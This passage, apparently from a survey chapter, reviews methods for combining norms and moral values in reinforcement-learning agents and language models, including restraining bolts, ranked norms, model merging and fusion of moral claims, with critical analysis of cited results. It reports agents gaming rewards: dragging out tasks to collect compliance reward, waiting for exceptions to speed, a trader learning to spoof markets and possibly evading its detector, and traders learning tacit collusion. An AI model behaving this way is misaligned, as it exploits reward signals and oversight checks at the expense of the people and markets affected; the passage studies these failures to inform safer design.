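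Another reason not to embed a norm reward learned by a neural network is that strict priority suits norms that an agent either keeps or breaks. Such a network gives slightly different scores to almost every action, so two actions rarely tie. The meal reward, which under strict priority only breaks ties, would then almost never count, and the robot would just imitate the staff, including which hand they carry the tray in.

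### Restraining bolts

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) describe a set of logical rules that an authority attaches to a learning agent, which gets extra reward for satisfying them. They call this a restraining bolt, after the device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey. The rules can refer to the order of events and to things that the agent's own sensors don't detect.

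That version can go wrong when the rules are norms. An agent also complies with a norm when the norm does not apply, so it may drag out its task to collect more reward for compliance. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, penalise violations instead. A small state machine for each norm tracks whether a violation is under way, and the agent sees the machine's current state. With this record of the past, which the 2018 Pac-Man orchestrator lacked, the agent can follow deadlines, exceptions, and duties that arise only after it has broken another norm.

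What they prove depends on whether the norms conflict:

- **No conflict.** If every state offers at least one action that is best for all the norms, some policy minimises the expected violations of every norm at once, with later violations discounted.
- **Conflict.** The builder ranks the norms. Among all policies, one keeps those with the fewest violations of the top norm, then among these the ones with the fewest violations of the next, and so on. Such a policy always exists, and any policy that is optimal under the penalties their algorithm calculates is one of them.

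This is a lexicographic order with the job ranked last. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

In one test, a merchant had to reach a market before sunset and, as a lower priority, keep out of dangerous areas. Every route to the market crossed at least one such area. The merchant crossed one and avoided the next, even though crossing it would have brought in more goods. Without the rule about reaching the market, the merchant circled near home until time ran out.

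The calculated penalty was 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though going to the market was the higher-ranked norm. This is probably because the merchant also earns money at the market, so a small penalty was enough to make it go there. Reading the penalties as a measure of importance would reverse the ranking, so it is better to inspect the ranking itself.

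Each norm has its own Q-function, so an operator can easily suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. The result is approximate, because the Q-values are still based on the agent following its old policy afterwards. A norm that nobody foresaw needs a new state machine, new penalties and more training. Calculating the penalties is also slow and takes a lot of memory, because the algorithm compares every policy that is best under some set of weights. For the merchant's two norms, this took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

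### When a strict ranking backfires

Under a strict ranking of norms, a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions will stay in the garage. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, and no lower-ranked benefit can outweigh that risk. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use this example to argue for a softer ranking in their 2026 work with neural networks.

Each candidate policy's score is a weighted sum of its compliance with each norm, as a share of the maximum, and its task reward, as a share of the highest possible. With two norms, the higher one has weight b², the lower one has weight b and the task has weight 1. If b = 10, one percentage point on the higher norm counts as much as ten on the lower one. Sherali and Soyster proved in 1983 that a large enough b reproduces a strict ranking whenever some solution satisfies it. In a test with two conflicting norms, raising b brought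 slight gains on the higher norm and large losses on the lower one.

The researchers then search for penalties that produce a high-scoring policy. In one version of Pac-Man, the first norm required the agent to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, while a lower-ranked norm forbade eating ghosts at all. One of their two learning algorithms broke the first norm in about 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts, close to the single ghost that the ranking required. The other broke it in about 41% of games and won only 18% of them.

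The search also takes a lot of computation and must be repeated whenever a norm is added. Each set of norms required 100 trials, with five policies trained in each. The longest training runs took about five hours per policy on one processor core, and at that length a full search takes about 2,500 core-hours.

Rule-based treatments of the no-ghost game, such as the normative supervisor, avoid the search. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* also sets priorities among its norms to settle conflicts. Under the plain no-ghost rule, agents using two methods that plan around forbidden moves ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game, more than agents trained with restraining bolts. When the rule permitted eating the blue ghost, the bolts had no clear advantage. The planners needed less practice but relied on a hand-built model of the game.

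### Several stakeholders and one judge

Alcaraz's thesis combines ranking with the argument graphs used for exceptions. Each stakeholder has an avatar, which stores the facts the stakeholder considers relevant and the arguments that follow from them. After each action during training, a judge merges the avatars' arguments about each norm into one graph and works out whether the norm applies. One norm, for example, forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar contains the argument that taxis may stop briefly, and the police avatar contains an argument that defeats this one if there is a parking space nearby. If two stakeholders' arguments attack each other and nothing else settles the conflict, a fixed ranking of stakeholders does.

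This merging lets one party's good argument defeat another's, which a vote on the final verdicts would not. It also means that a stakeholder loses every deadlock with a higher-ranked one. The avatars are not needed after training, so a company can keep its reasons private. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident.

The agent learns one Q-function for expected reward and another for expected violations. In strict lexicographic selection, it keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz also proposes a relaxed version that keeps any action whose expected violations are within a margin δ of the minimum.

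| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward | Strict choice | Choice with δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | Yes | No |
| b | 1 | 20 | No | No |
| c | 0.2 | 15 | No | Yes |

Alcaraz tested both versions in a 10 × 10 grid, where a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping illegally. In the basic task, the taxi committed no violations and earned 77 of 79 possible points. It lost two points because it could not tell when morning was about to end. With an extra reward for collecting a passenger, it earned the maximum of 140.5, partly by waiting until an exception let it speed, which is a form of norm avoidance. It also obeyed when an operator switched the speeding exception off at random. In the last task, a short cut crossed one pavement tile. The strict agent kept to the road, while the relaxed agent, with a margin of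 one violation, took the short cut and earned more.

These results show that the mechanism works on a tiny map with two hand-written avatars. The margin applies to each decision separately, so it does not limit the total number of violations. On the meal round, cutting across is always exactly one violation worse than going round, so a robot with a margin of one would block the television at every meal without ever exceeding the margin. A builder who wants to permit one violation a week has to include a count of past violations in the state.

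Operators can switch known norms on and off after training if the agent was trained with those switches. Alcaraz says operators cannot add new norms, because the agent would not have learned what those norms require.

### Whether ethics can be one number

Ghasemi and Crowley object to both weighting and rule-following. They argue that a single reward combines different moral considerations into one signal, which hides the trade-offs and encourages the agent to exploit the signal's flaws, and that fixed rules fail when situations are ambiguous or conditions change. They prefer to train virtues, meaning habits that persist when incentives or partners change. A builder could test an agent's honesty, for instance, by starting to reward dishonesty.

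One technique Ghasemi and Crowley discuss subtracts a penalty from the task reward for every departure from a "virtue prior", a simple policy that represents good character. In a small game about honesty, a larger penalty made the honest action more frequent. But the agent still maximises a single number, the reward minus λ times the departure, where λ is a trade-off weight. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that reducing the objective to one number may be unavoidable in standard reinforcement learning.

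A general reply to their objection relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, one can describe the agent as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. According to the reply, any agent that always acts consistently therefore has such a function, whether or not its builder wrote one down. An agent without one could prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and would have no stable choice among the three.

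The reply is correct, but several agents a builder might choose are not consistent in this sense. Alcaraz's relaxed selection can produce such a cycle. Take three actions with 0, 0.2 and 0.4 expected violations and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. With a margin of 0.3, the agent prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third. Variance voting is also inconsistent, because adding a button that nobody would press can change its choice. A strict ranking breaks a different condition, since no benefit can compensate for even the smallest risk. It behaves like a weighted sum only if differences in risk have a minimum size, so that a large enough weight can make even the smallest difference outweigh any benefit.

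Knowing that a utility exists is also not enough to build the agent. The utility may depend on the whole history of events, and a person may be able to calculate it only after watching what the agent does. The stronger part of the virtue argument is therefore about design. Keeping a separate value for each norm, as restraining bolts do, lets people see a trade-off and dispute it even if the last step adds everything up, though they still have to decide how to resolve it.

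### Choosing between the methods

The table compares these two approaches with the earlier ones. "Switching" means the 2018 orchestrator and "voting" means variance voting.

| Method | What adding a norm requires | Guarantee | Needs a common scale? | Can it compromise? | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Train a norm policy, then retrain the orchestrator | None about violations | Yes | Only if a component proposes the compromise | Which policy acted at each step |
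| Voting | Retrain all the components together | Rescaling one theory changes nothing, but training may not settle | No | Yes | Each theory's vote on each action |
| Policy aggregation | Learn the new reward, then recalculate the policy | Some policy ranks above about 37% for every party | No | Yes | Each party's reward and its rank for the policy |
| Combined rewards | Learn or write the reward, then find new weights and retrain | Embedding makes the best policy ethical, if that is possible; MORAL only approximates an efficient trade-off | No, because answers or a priority set the weights | MORAL can; embedding puts the norm first | The weights, but not the reason for an action |
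| Ranked norms | Write the norm, then find new penalties and retrain | Fewest violations in order of rank, with exact penalties | No | Only if the ranking is relaxed | The written norms, their ranking and any violations |

For the care home, the choice depends on how the builder learned each norm. A few serious rules whose violations staff can clearly define, such as not running into residents, belong in a ranking with some tolerance for risk. Norms learned from watching people are safer as weighted rewards, with weights based on the residents' answers, because a ranking would make every learned habit binding. Switching remains useful when the policies come from different makers who will not share their rewards, or when the home cannot afford to retrain the whole robot for each new norm discovered.

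## Combining language models trained on different values

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action can be either the next token (a word or part of a word) or a whole answer. The care home might use language models to advise residents' families, with one tuned to value care, another loyalty, and so on. The arbiter has more options than the Pac-Man orchestrator had. It can choose one model's answer, rewrite several answers into one, mix the models' probabilities for each token, or average their internal weights into one new model.

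The arbiter usually has no Q-values to compare, because a language model produces probabilities and not estimates of future reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) offers a partial substitute. This common tuning method trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, give the formula for the reward that such a model implicitly assigns to an answer y to a prompt x:

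β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x).

Here π is the tuned model, π₀ is the model before tuning, β is a constant that the engineer sets, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. An arbiter could use this formula to compare answers, but as in maximum entropy IRL, the scale of the reward reflects how consistent people's choices were, not how much the value matters.

### Rewriting several answers into one

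Djallel Bouneffouf, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on policy orchestration, has since worked on several systems that combine language models. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train five copies of the Open Assistant model. Each copy's reward came from a classifier for one of five values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Training raised the share of answers that fitted the target value, for example from 74.7% to 96.7% for care, but the classifiers that supplied the rewards also scored the answers.

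A sixth model, the aggregator, receives the question, the five answers and a moral profile, which lists how strongly the user holds each value. It was trained to reproduce human-revised answers from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of about 114,000 questions and replies with moral annotations. Its answers shared more wording with the human-revised ones than those of Open Assistant or two Llama 2 models did. A Llama 2 model that was only instructed to combine the five answers did worst, so the aggregator's training seems to matter as much as the components'. But only the aggregator was trained on the corpus, so some of its lead may come from matching the corpus's style. Dognin and colleagues didn't test whether changing a user's profile changes the answer in the right direction.

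### Splitting answers into moral claims

Whole answers are awkward to merge because they often contain several claims, some of which conflict with claims in the other answers. *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, March 2026) proposed combining the individual claims instead.

1. Five copies of Open Assistant, each tuned with DPO on one of the five values, answer the question.
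2. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, splits the answers into "moral units", each of which makes one moral claim.
3. A classifier gives every unit five scores, one for each value. The system treats each value's scores as a separate scorer.
4. The system combines the scorers in every possible group of two or more. There are 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 groups of four and 1 group of five, which makes 26 combinations.
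5. The system selects the best unit from these combinations, and a language model rewrites it as an answer to the question.

The five tuned models produce the claims and the classifier scores them, so a claim from the loyalty model can win on a high fairness score.

Splitting can also separate a claim from its reason. In one example, the care model recommended promoting a child's intelligence so that the child would grow up healthy and prosperous. The system turned this into separate claims that intelligence matters, health matters and prosperity matters. Advice to tell a resident the truth unless he is too ill to hear it could lose its exception in the same way.

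The scorers can be combined by averaging their scores or by averaging their ranks. In an example from figure skating, two judges give a skater 10, the highest mark of the competition, and a third gives the skater 7, the lowest. Averaging the scores puts that skater last of eight, while averaging the ranks puts the skater second. Averaging ranks therefore limits the influence of one extreme score, but it discards how strongly a scorer prefers one claim to another.

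Wu and colleagues also tried weighting the scorers by their "cognitive diversity". They compared two scorers by sorting each one's marks from highest to lowest and taking roughly the root-mean-square difference between the sorted lists. A scorer's diversity strength is its average difference from the others. This is a poor measure of moral disagreement because sorting removes the information about which claim received which mark. If one scorer gives three claims 1, 0.5 and 0 and another gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, they rank the claims in opposite orders, but their diversity is zero. The weighting made almost no difference to the results.

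The best version scored 0.8849 on the main measure, BERTScore, compared with 0.8663 for the best single model. BERTScore uses a language model to compare an answer's meaning with that of a human reference. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, the scores were 0.1692 and 0.1376. Averaging ranks did slightly better than averaging scores on both measures.

This comparison is seriously flawed because the system chose among the 26 candidates by comparing them with the human-revised answer, which was also used for scoring. The rival methods were not given that answer, and no such answer exists when a real user asks a question.

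### Adding layers

The August 2026 version, *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* by the same three researchers, describes a system that selects its answer without the key and scores pairs of units instead of single ones. Each layer combines the five scorers in 26 groups, using four methods for each group, and keeps the five of the resulting 104 scorers with the highest diversity strength. The process stops after six layers or when the highest diversity strength falls below 0.05. The system then averages the last five scorers' ranks and rewrites the top pair as an answer.

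| Method | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Merge the five whole answers | 0.8621 |
| Best single model | 0.8663 |
| Two rounds of debate between the five models | 0.8698 |
| Best result from Dognin and colleagues' approach | 0.8754 |
| Split the answers and pick a pair of units at random | 0.8827 |
| March 2026 system | 0.8849 |
| August 2026 system, one layer | 0.9007 |
| August 2026 system, up to six layers | 0.9098 |

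Even a random pair of units beats debate and the earlier aggregator. About 43% of the gain over merging whole answers comes from splitting the answers and picking at random, probably because the human answers are short and usually contain only one or two moral ideas, so any short answer resembles them more closely. Using the top two pairs instead of one lowered the score to 0.8936. The selection method accounts for the rest of the gain, so it finds claims closer to what people wrote. This similarity doesn't show whether the answers treat each value fairly, and Wu and colleagues say that human evaluation will be essential.

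The evidence for the extra layers is less convincing. In a separate test, the researchers combined five ordinary classifiers to judge whether an action was clearly wrong. The best combination in the first layer was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the finished three-layer system and 89.7% for the best single classifier. The researchers picked that first-layer combination after seeing the results, which favors it, but the comparison still gives no reason to add layers.

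The system is contextual only in a narrow sense. It recalculates the weights and varies the number of layers for each question, but both depend only on how the scorers spread their marks. Of the 11,375 test questions, 1,552 stopped after one layer and 74 reached the sixth. Unlike Dognin and colleagues' aggregator, the system has no user profile, so a daughter asking about her father's care would get the same treatment whatever her values were. It also does not consider whether a moral theory's forecasts are reliable in the situation, which Szabo and Modgil propose that agents with moral uncertainty should do.

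### Mixing output probabilities

An arbiter can also combine the models as they generate text. The simplest way is to average their probabilities for the next token. Another is to multiply the probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. Geoffrey Hinton introduced this second method in 1999 as a "product of experts", and in 2021 Alisa Liu and colleagues used a version of it, DExperts, to steer a language model away from toxic text.

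The two methods treat compromise differently. Suppose the father asks whether he will ever go home, and each model can advise the daughter to tell him, to wait or to deny it. One model gives these options probabilities of 84%, 15% and 1%, and the other gives 1%, 15% and 84%.

| Method | Tell him | Wait | Deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 42.5% | 15% | 42.5% |
| Multiply them, with equal weights | 27.5% | 45% | 27.5% |

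With equal weights, one takes the square root of each product before rescaling. Multiplication favours waiting because neither model gives it a very low probability. It also gives each model a near-veto, since an option with a probability near zero under one model stays unlikely whatever probability the other model gives it.

If both models started from the same base and had the same β, multiplying their probabilities for whole answers would give the ideal policy for a weighted sum of their implicit rewards. Multiplying them token by token would not, because each model's probability for the next token depends on how that model would finish the answer. For example, both models might be likely to start with "Tell", but one would continue with "him everything" and the other with "him nothing". The mixture would then give "Tell" a high probability even though the models favor opposite endings.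 Adding separately trained Q-values leads to the same mistake. Mixing also requires the models to share a vocabulary, and the compute needed to run them grows with the number of values.

### Averaging model weights

Merging the weights produces a single model that costs no more to run than one component. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the base model and θᵢ for those of the copy tuned on value i, the merged model has weights

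θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …,

where the λs set how much each value counts. Wortsman and colleagues averaged tuned models in this way in 2022, and Ilharco and colleagues developed the arithmetic of these weight changes in 2023. Jang and colleagues applied merging to personal preferences in the same year, in *Personalized Soups*.

Averaging two models' weights can produce behaviour that differs from the average of their behaviours. For example, in a tiny network whose output is the product of its two weights, a copy with weights 2 and 0.5 and a copy with weights 0.5 and 2 both output 1, but averaging them gives two weights of 1.25 and an output of about 1.56. Merging relies on the weights of tuned copies of one base model staying close enough together for such effects to be small.

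Merging language models sometimes works well. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that averaging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version can improve alignment and calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy). Merging models with different values is harder. Xu and colleagues tuned copies of Llama 2 for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and scored their answers with a separate reward model for each value.

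| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 |
| Tuned for helpfulness only | 2.37 | −2.56 | −6.53 |
| Tuned for harmlessness only | −1.62 | 1.12 | −14.39 |
| Tuned for honesty only | 1.46 | −0.85 | 3.80 |
| Plain merge of tuned models | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 |
| One model trained on all three together | 1.78 | 0.46 | 2.04 |
| Merge after filtering the data | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 |

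The honesty model does better than the plain merge on all three values, so it Pareto-dominates the merge. This is a stronger result than the difference in their averages across the values (1.47 for the honesty model and 0.19 for the merge), because those averages combine incomparable scales. The merge is even less harmless than the base model, although one of its components was trained for harmlessness.

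Xu and colleagues improved the merge by filtering the training data. For each pair of answers, they measured how much higher each value's reward model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one, and discarded pairs for which these margins differed too much between values. With two values, a strict threshold keeps only the pairs in which the same answer scores higher on both. Most of the benefit appeared before merging. In an experiment with two values, filtering alone raised the helpfulness model's harmlessness score from −2.56 to 0.12.

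However, filtering removes the cases an arbiter is needed to settle. The models learn to give answers that are both helpful and harmless, but get little training in choosing between the two when they conflict. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) instead trains the weight changes for different values to be statistically independent. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 0.75 on average, better than the plain merge but well below filtering.

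### Predicting when a merge will fail

Merging often fails outside ethics too. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 random groups of eight models tuned for ordinary language tasks. Only one group kept its performance within 10% of the original models, and in about two thirds of the groups the worst loss was more than 30%. The choice of tasks mattered much more than the merging method. Differences in how the models represented their inputs predicted failure, but conflicts between the weight changes hardly did.

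Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found that a different statistic, based on the variance of the weight changes across the models, can give a warning. After fixing a danger threshold, they correctly predicted the outcomes of 12 of 14 new merges. They agree with Cao and colleagues that counting weights that move in opposite directions does not help.

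In one of their merges, a mathematics model solved 84.4% of a set of school maths problems and a coding model solved 81.8%, but the plain average of the two models solved 22.0%. Lee and colleagues raised this to 81.4% by shrinking the averaged change and setting its smallest parts to zero. Neither study tested moral values, where a failed merge may be harder to notice because wrong answers can still read well.

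An engineer can also wait until a question arrives to combine the components. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of 19 values. For each question, the system multiplies each value's importance to the user by its relevance to the question, then applies the adapters for the two values with the highest products. Suppose the daughter scores 1.2 for caring, 0.8 for tradition and −0.5 for achievement, relative to her own average. If the relevance of these values to her question is 0.5, 1 and 1 respectively, the products are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.5, so the system applies the adapters for tradition and caring.

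In tests with 152 real value profiles, the rank correlation between users' values and those in the answers rose from 0.13 for the base model to 0.38 with adapters alone, and to 0.52 when the prompt also named the relevant values. Ratings of the reasoning fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5 with an automated judge, and from 4.1 to 3.9 with human raters. The system was worst at expressing values such as power and achievement, perhaps because they conflict with the model's cautious defaults. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that adding adapters together assumes the values are independent, and that opposing values may partly cancel out.

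### Teaching a model one moral framework

Any method of combining models depends on each model keeping its values in unfamiliar cases. *MoralReason* tested whether a 4-billion-parameter model did so when tuned separately for utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning. The reward was 3 points for choosing the action that fitted the framework, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear decision. The model could earn up to 2 more points for using the framework's vocabulary.

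Each version was trained on 119 two-option dilemmas and then tested on 50 new ones, with no mention of the framework in the prompt. On a scale where the scores for the three frameworks add up to 1, the utilitarian version's score for its own framework rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological version's rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue ethics version did not improve on the original 0.586.

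Some of the training carried over, but the scores exaggerate the effect. They come from a softmax, a formula that can magnify differences. At a temperature of 0.1, for instance, a model that agreed with utilitarianism in 80% of dilemmas and with each of the other frameworks in 40% would score 0.965. The researchers also reported the best score from any stage of training, and they used the same 50 dilemmas to choose it. The deontological version got worse after the halfway point. The new dilemmas came from the same dataset as the old ones, and another language model had decided which action fitted each framework. The researchers never combined the three versions.

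### Do moral judgments add up?

Most ways of combining values assume that an overall judgment is roughly the sum of separate ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested this assumption on ten models. Each model first compared people described by one act each, which gave every act a chess-style rating. It then compared people described by two acts each.

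The sum of the ratings for a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in the person's overall rating. But a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong rated 35 points higher (equivalent to a 55% chance of winning in chess) than a person with two minor virtues, even though the sums were almost equal. All ten models showed this preference. Human raters were more divided, and agreed with the models in 62% of such comparisons.

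This supports adding up judgments as a first approximation, though a system that does so will treat extreme acts differently from a single model judging the whole case. The study concerns how one model weighs two acts, so it gives no direct support for merging separately trained models. Evidence from inside models is mixed. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) found that internal directions representing values combine across some conflicts but not others. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) found that switching off the attention heads (small processing units) associated with any one of harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty also changed the other two, because the heads overlap. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate different kinds of good. Separately trained values are therefore likely to combine only partially, and to interfere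 most when engineers merge weights.

Combining models could still cancel out individual mistakes. If five models are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues found that models from nine providers tended to depart from simple addition in the same cases (a correlation of 0.565). Five copies of one base model probably share even more of their errors.

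### From written advice to action

All the fusion, merging and adapter experiments above evaluated written answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) put nine individual language models, rather than combined ones, in the role of agents. In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak and must either enter a code to intervene or wait for legal review. The others involve selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and disclosing a financial company's data policy. Each scripted history ends in one decision.

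The researchers did not define a correct choice for the ambiguous cases. They argue that any coherent policy must meet four conditions. Its decisions should not change with irrelevant wording, should move in only one direction as the stakes rise, and should not be close to random. It should also avoid an option when everyone affected prefers another that the relevant authorities permit.

No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. With the stakes held constant, rewording changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models changed by more than 50 points at least once. Success in one scenario did not predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a combined score of 0.99 out of 1 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the data policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently disclosed the policy details, but kept doing so after the legal team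 had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned. Three scripted scenarios are too few for such a general claim, especially as several models scored almost perfectly on one of them. The requirement that an agent not choose at random is also debatable, since a policy that is fair to several stakeholders may randomise on purpose. The models' sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss. If a loyalty component changes its vote when someone rephrases the question, no choice of weights will make the vote represent loyalty. An arbiter could show each component several phrasings and average its verdicts, but this would not correct an error that occurs with every phrasing.

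Written advice about the leak can mention both closing the valve and waiting for approval, and a system that selects moral units might score well for including both, but an agent has to do one or the other. A plan assembled from parts of two sensible plans may not be sensible itself. For an agent that uses tools, it is therefore safer to let each component judge complete proposed actions, as the voting methods do, than to combine parts of the components' answers.

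## Trading and allocating resources for several parties

Suppose a brokerage builds an agent with two components, one trained on the firm's profit and the other on fairness to the client. For each order, the agent can trade aggressively, trade moderately or not trade.

| Action | Profit | Fairness to the client | Sum | Sum with profit in smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive trade | 10 | −9 | 1 | 91 |
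| Moderate trade | 7 | −2 | 5 | 68 |
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that adds the values selects the moderate trade. But if the firm measures profit in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands, every profit figure grows tenfold and the agent selects the aggressive trade.

Variance voting, which divides each component's scores by their spread, selects the moderate trade whichever of the two units is used. When both components have equal weight, the rescaled scores add up to about −0.35 for the aggressive trade, 0.75 for the moderate trade and −0.40 for no trade.

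An orchestrator that switches between the two policies can never select the moderate trade, because the profit policy always proposes the aggressive trade and the fairness policy always proposes not trading. With equal weights and the original units, it picks the aggressive trade (1 against 0), which leaves the client worse off than simple addition would. Ranking fairness first stops the agent from trading.

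Under variance voting, an order the agent would never place can still change the result, as the doomsday button did in the trolley problem. This matters in markets, where an agent can usually place illegal orders. If the list also contains a manipulative order worth 5 to profit and −60 to fairness, the aggressive trade wins with a total of 1.59, against 1.05 for the moderate one. The firm should therefore delete forbidden orders from the list before the components vote.

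The trading and allocation studies discussed here are less ambitious than this example. None combined separately trained policies, and all ran in simulation.

### A trader that learned to manipulate the market

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand. A spoofer might buy some shares, place large buy orders just below the current price, wait for others to bid the price up, then sell the shares and cancel the orders. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) investigated whether a trading agent could learn to spoof by accident and how to prevent it.

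Byrd used a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders, ten of which were fast traders that predicted prices from the list of open orders. Byrd first wrote a spoofing agent by hand, recorded its activity and trained a neural network to recognise that activity. The network takes a trader's last 20 actions and outputs a score Θ between 0 and 1. For each action, it needs only the type (order or cancellation) and the side (buy or sell). On data held back from training, the network raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

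Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with a Q-learning agent rewarded only for profit, and it discovered spoofing on its own. Byrd tried two ways of using the detector to discourage this. The first multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by 1 − Θ. The second instead multiplies each action's Q-value by 1 − Θ before the agent chooses. For example, if two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the agent picks the first 73% of the time. If the detector gives the first action a score of 0.9, its Q-value falls to 0.2 and the agent picks it 31% of the time.

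| Trader | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average daily result for the order-reading traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy, written by hand | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Spoofing policy, written by hand | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner rewarded only for profit | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
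| Learner with reduced Q-values | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

(The last column leaves out the fastest of the ten traders.)

Byrd concludes that the guided learners stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the other traders' losses give some reason for doubt. The guided learners' detector score was more than 90% lower than the hand-written spoofer's, yet the order-reading traders still lost about half as much as they did to that spoofer. The guided learners also earned about 40 times as much as the honest traders. There may be an innocent explanation, since the guided learners could place patient orders below the market price and the restricted learner could not. But they may also have found a kind of manipulation that the detector does not recognise. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because Byrd defines spoofing as a high detector score. Byrd acknowledges that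 the guidance inhibits only what the detector recognises. It would help to know how often the patient orders were filled, because a spoofer tries to avoid having such orders filled.

Because Θ is a fraction, nobody has to decide how many dollars a unit of fairness is worth. But multiplying by a fraction is a weak deterrent when manipulation is very profitable. If spoofing earns 120 times as much as honest trading, roughly the ratio in the table, a score of 0.9 still leaves it 12 times as profitable. The second method also makes the agent more likely to choose a suspicious action when the action's Q-value is negative. For example, a score of 0.9 raises a Q-value of −2 to −0.2.

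The separately trained detector evaluates actions but doesn't propose any, so it is not a policy. This makes Byrd's second method more flexible than switching, because the agent can choose an action that is neither the most profitable nor the least suspicious.

### Harm from many agents at once

Byrd's detector examines one trader at a time, but some harms appear only in the combined behaviour of several traders who each place ordinary legal orders.

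Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated markets in which a few traders know what an asset is really worth. Trading heavily on this knowledge moves the price and reveals what they know, so these traders would all earn more if they all held back. Each is tempted to trade a little more than the others, and in a competitive market they give in. In the simulations, each informed trader was a separate Q-learning algorithm that was rewarded only for its own profit and could not communicate with the others, yet the traders learned to hold back.

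They did so for two different reasons, depending on the amount of random trading. When there was little random trading, and many other investors traded without regard to information, the price showed whether somebody had traded too heavily. The algorithms learned to respond to such a price by trading aggressively in the next round, which cost everyone money and made cheating unattractive. Across 1,000 simulated runs in one such market, profits were about 10% above the competitive level, which is roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn. When the researchers stopped giving the algorithms the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

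When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms didn't punish each other, and their extra profit came from a mistake in learning. An algorithm that places a large order at an unlucky moment loses heavily, gives large orders a low Q-value and stops trying them, so it never learns that they are profitable on average. If a lucky result makes it overestimate an action, it keeps repeating the action until the estimate is corrected. Large orders are the riskiest, so the algorithms abandon them too often. Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning mistake "artificial stupidity".

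Later work supports this division. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of agents to sell 100 units each over ten steps in a market where every sale lowers the price for both. All ten pairs sold more slowly at the start than competing traders would, and so got better prices. The researchers then forced one agent to make a larger first sale that would have paid off if the other had not reacted. The other agent responded by selling faster, and in all 10,000 test cases this cost the first agent more than it had gained. The second agent lost almost nothing by retaliating. But the simulated price had almost no random movement, so even a tiny departure from the usual pattern was visible. Random price movements in a real market might hide it.

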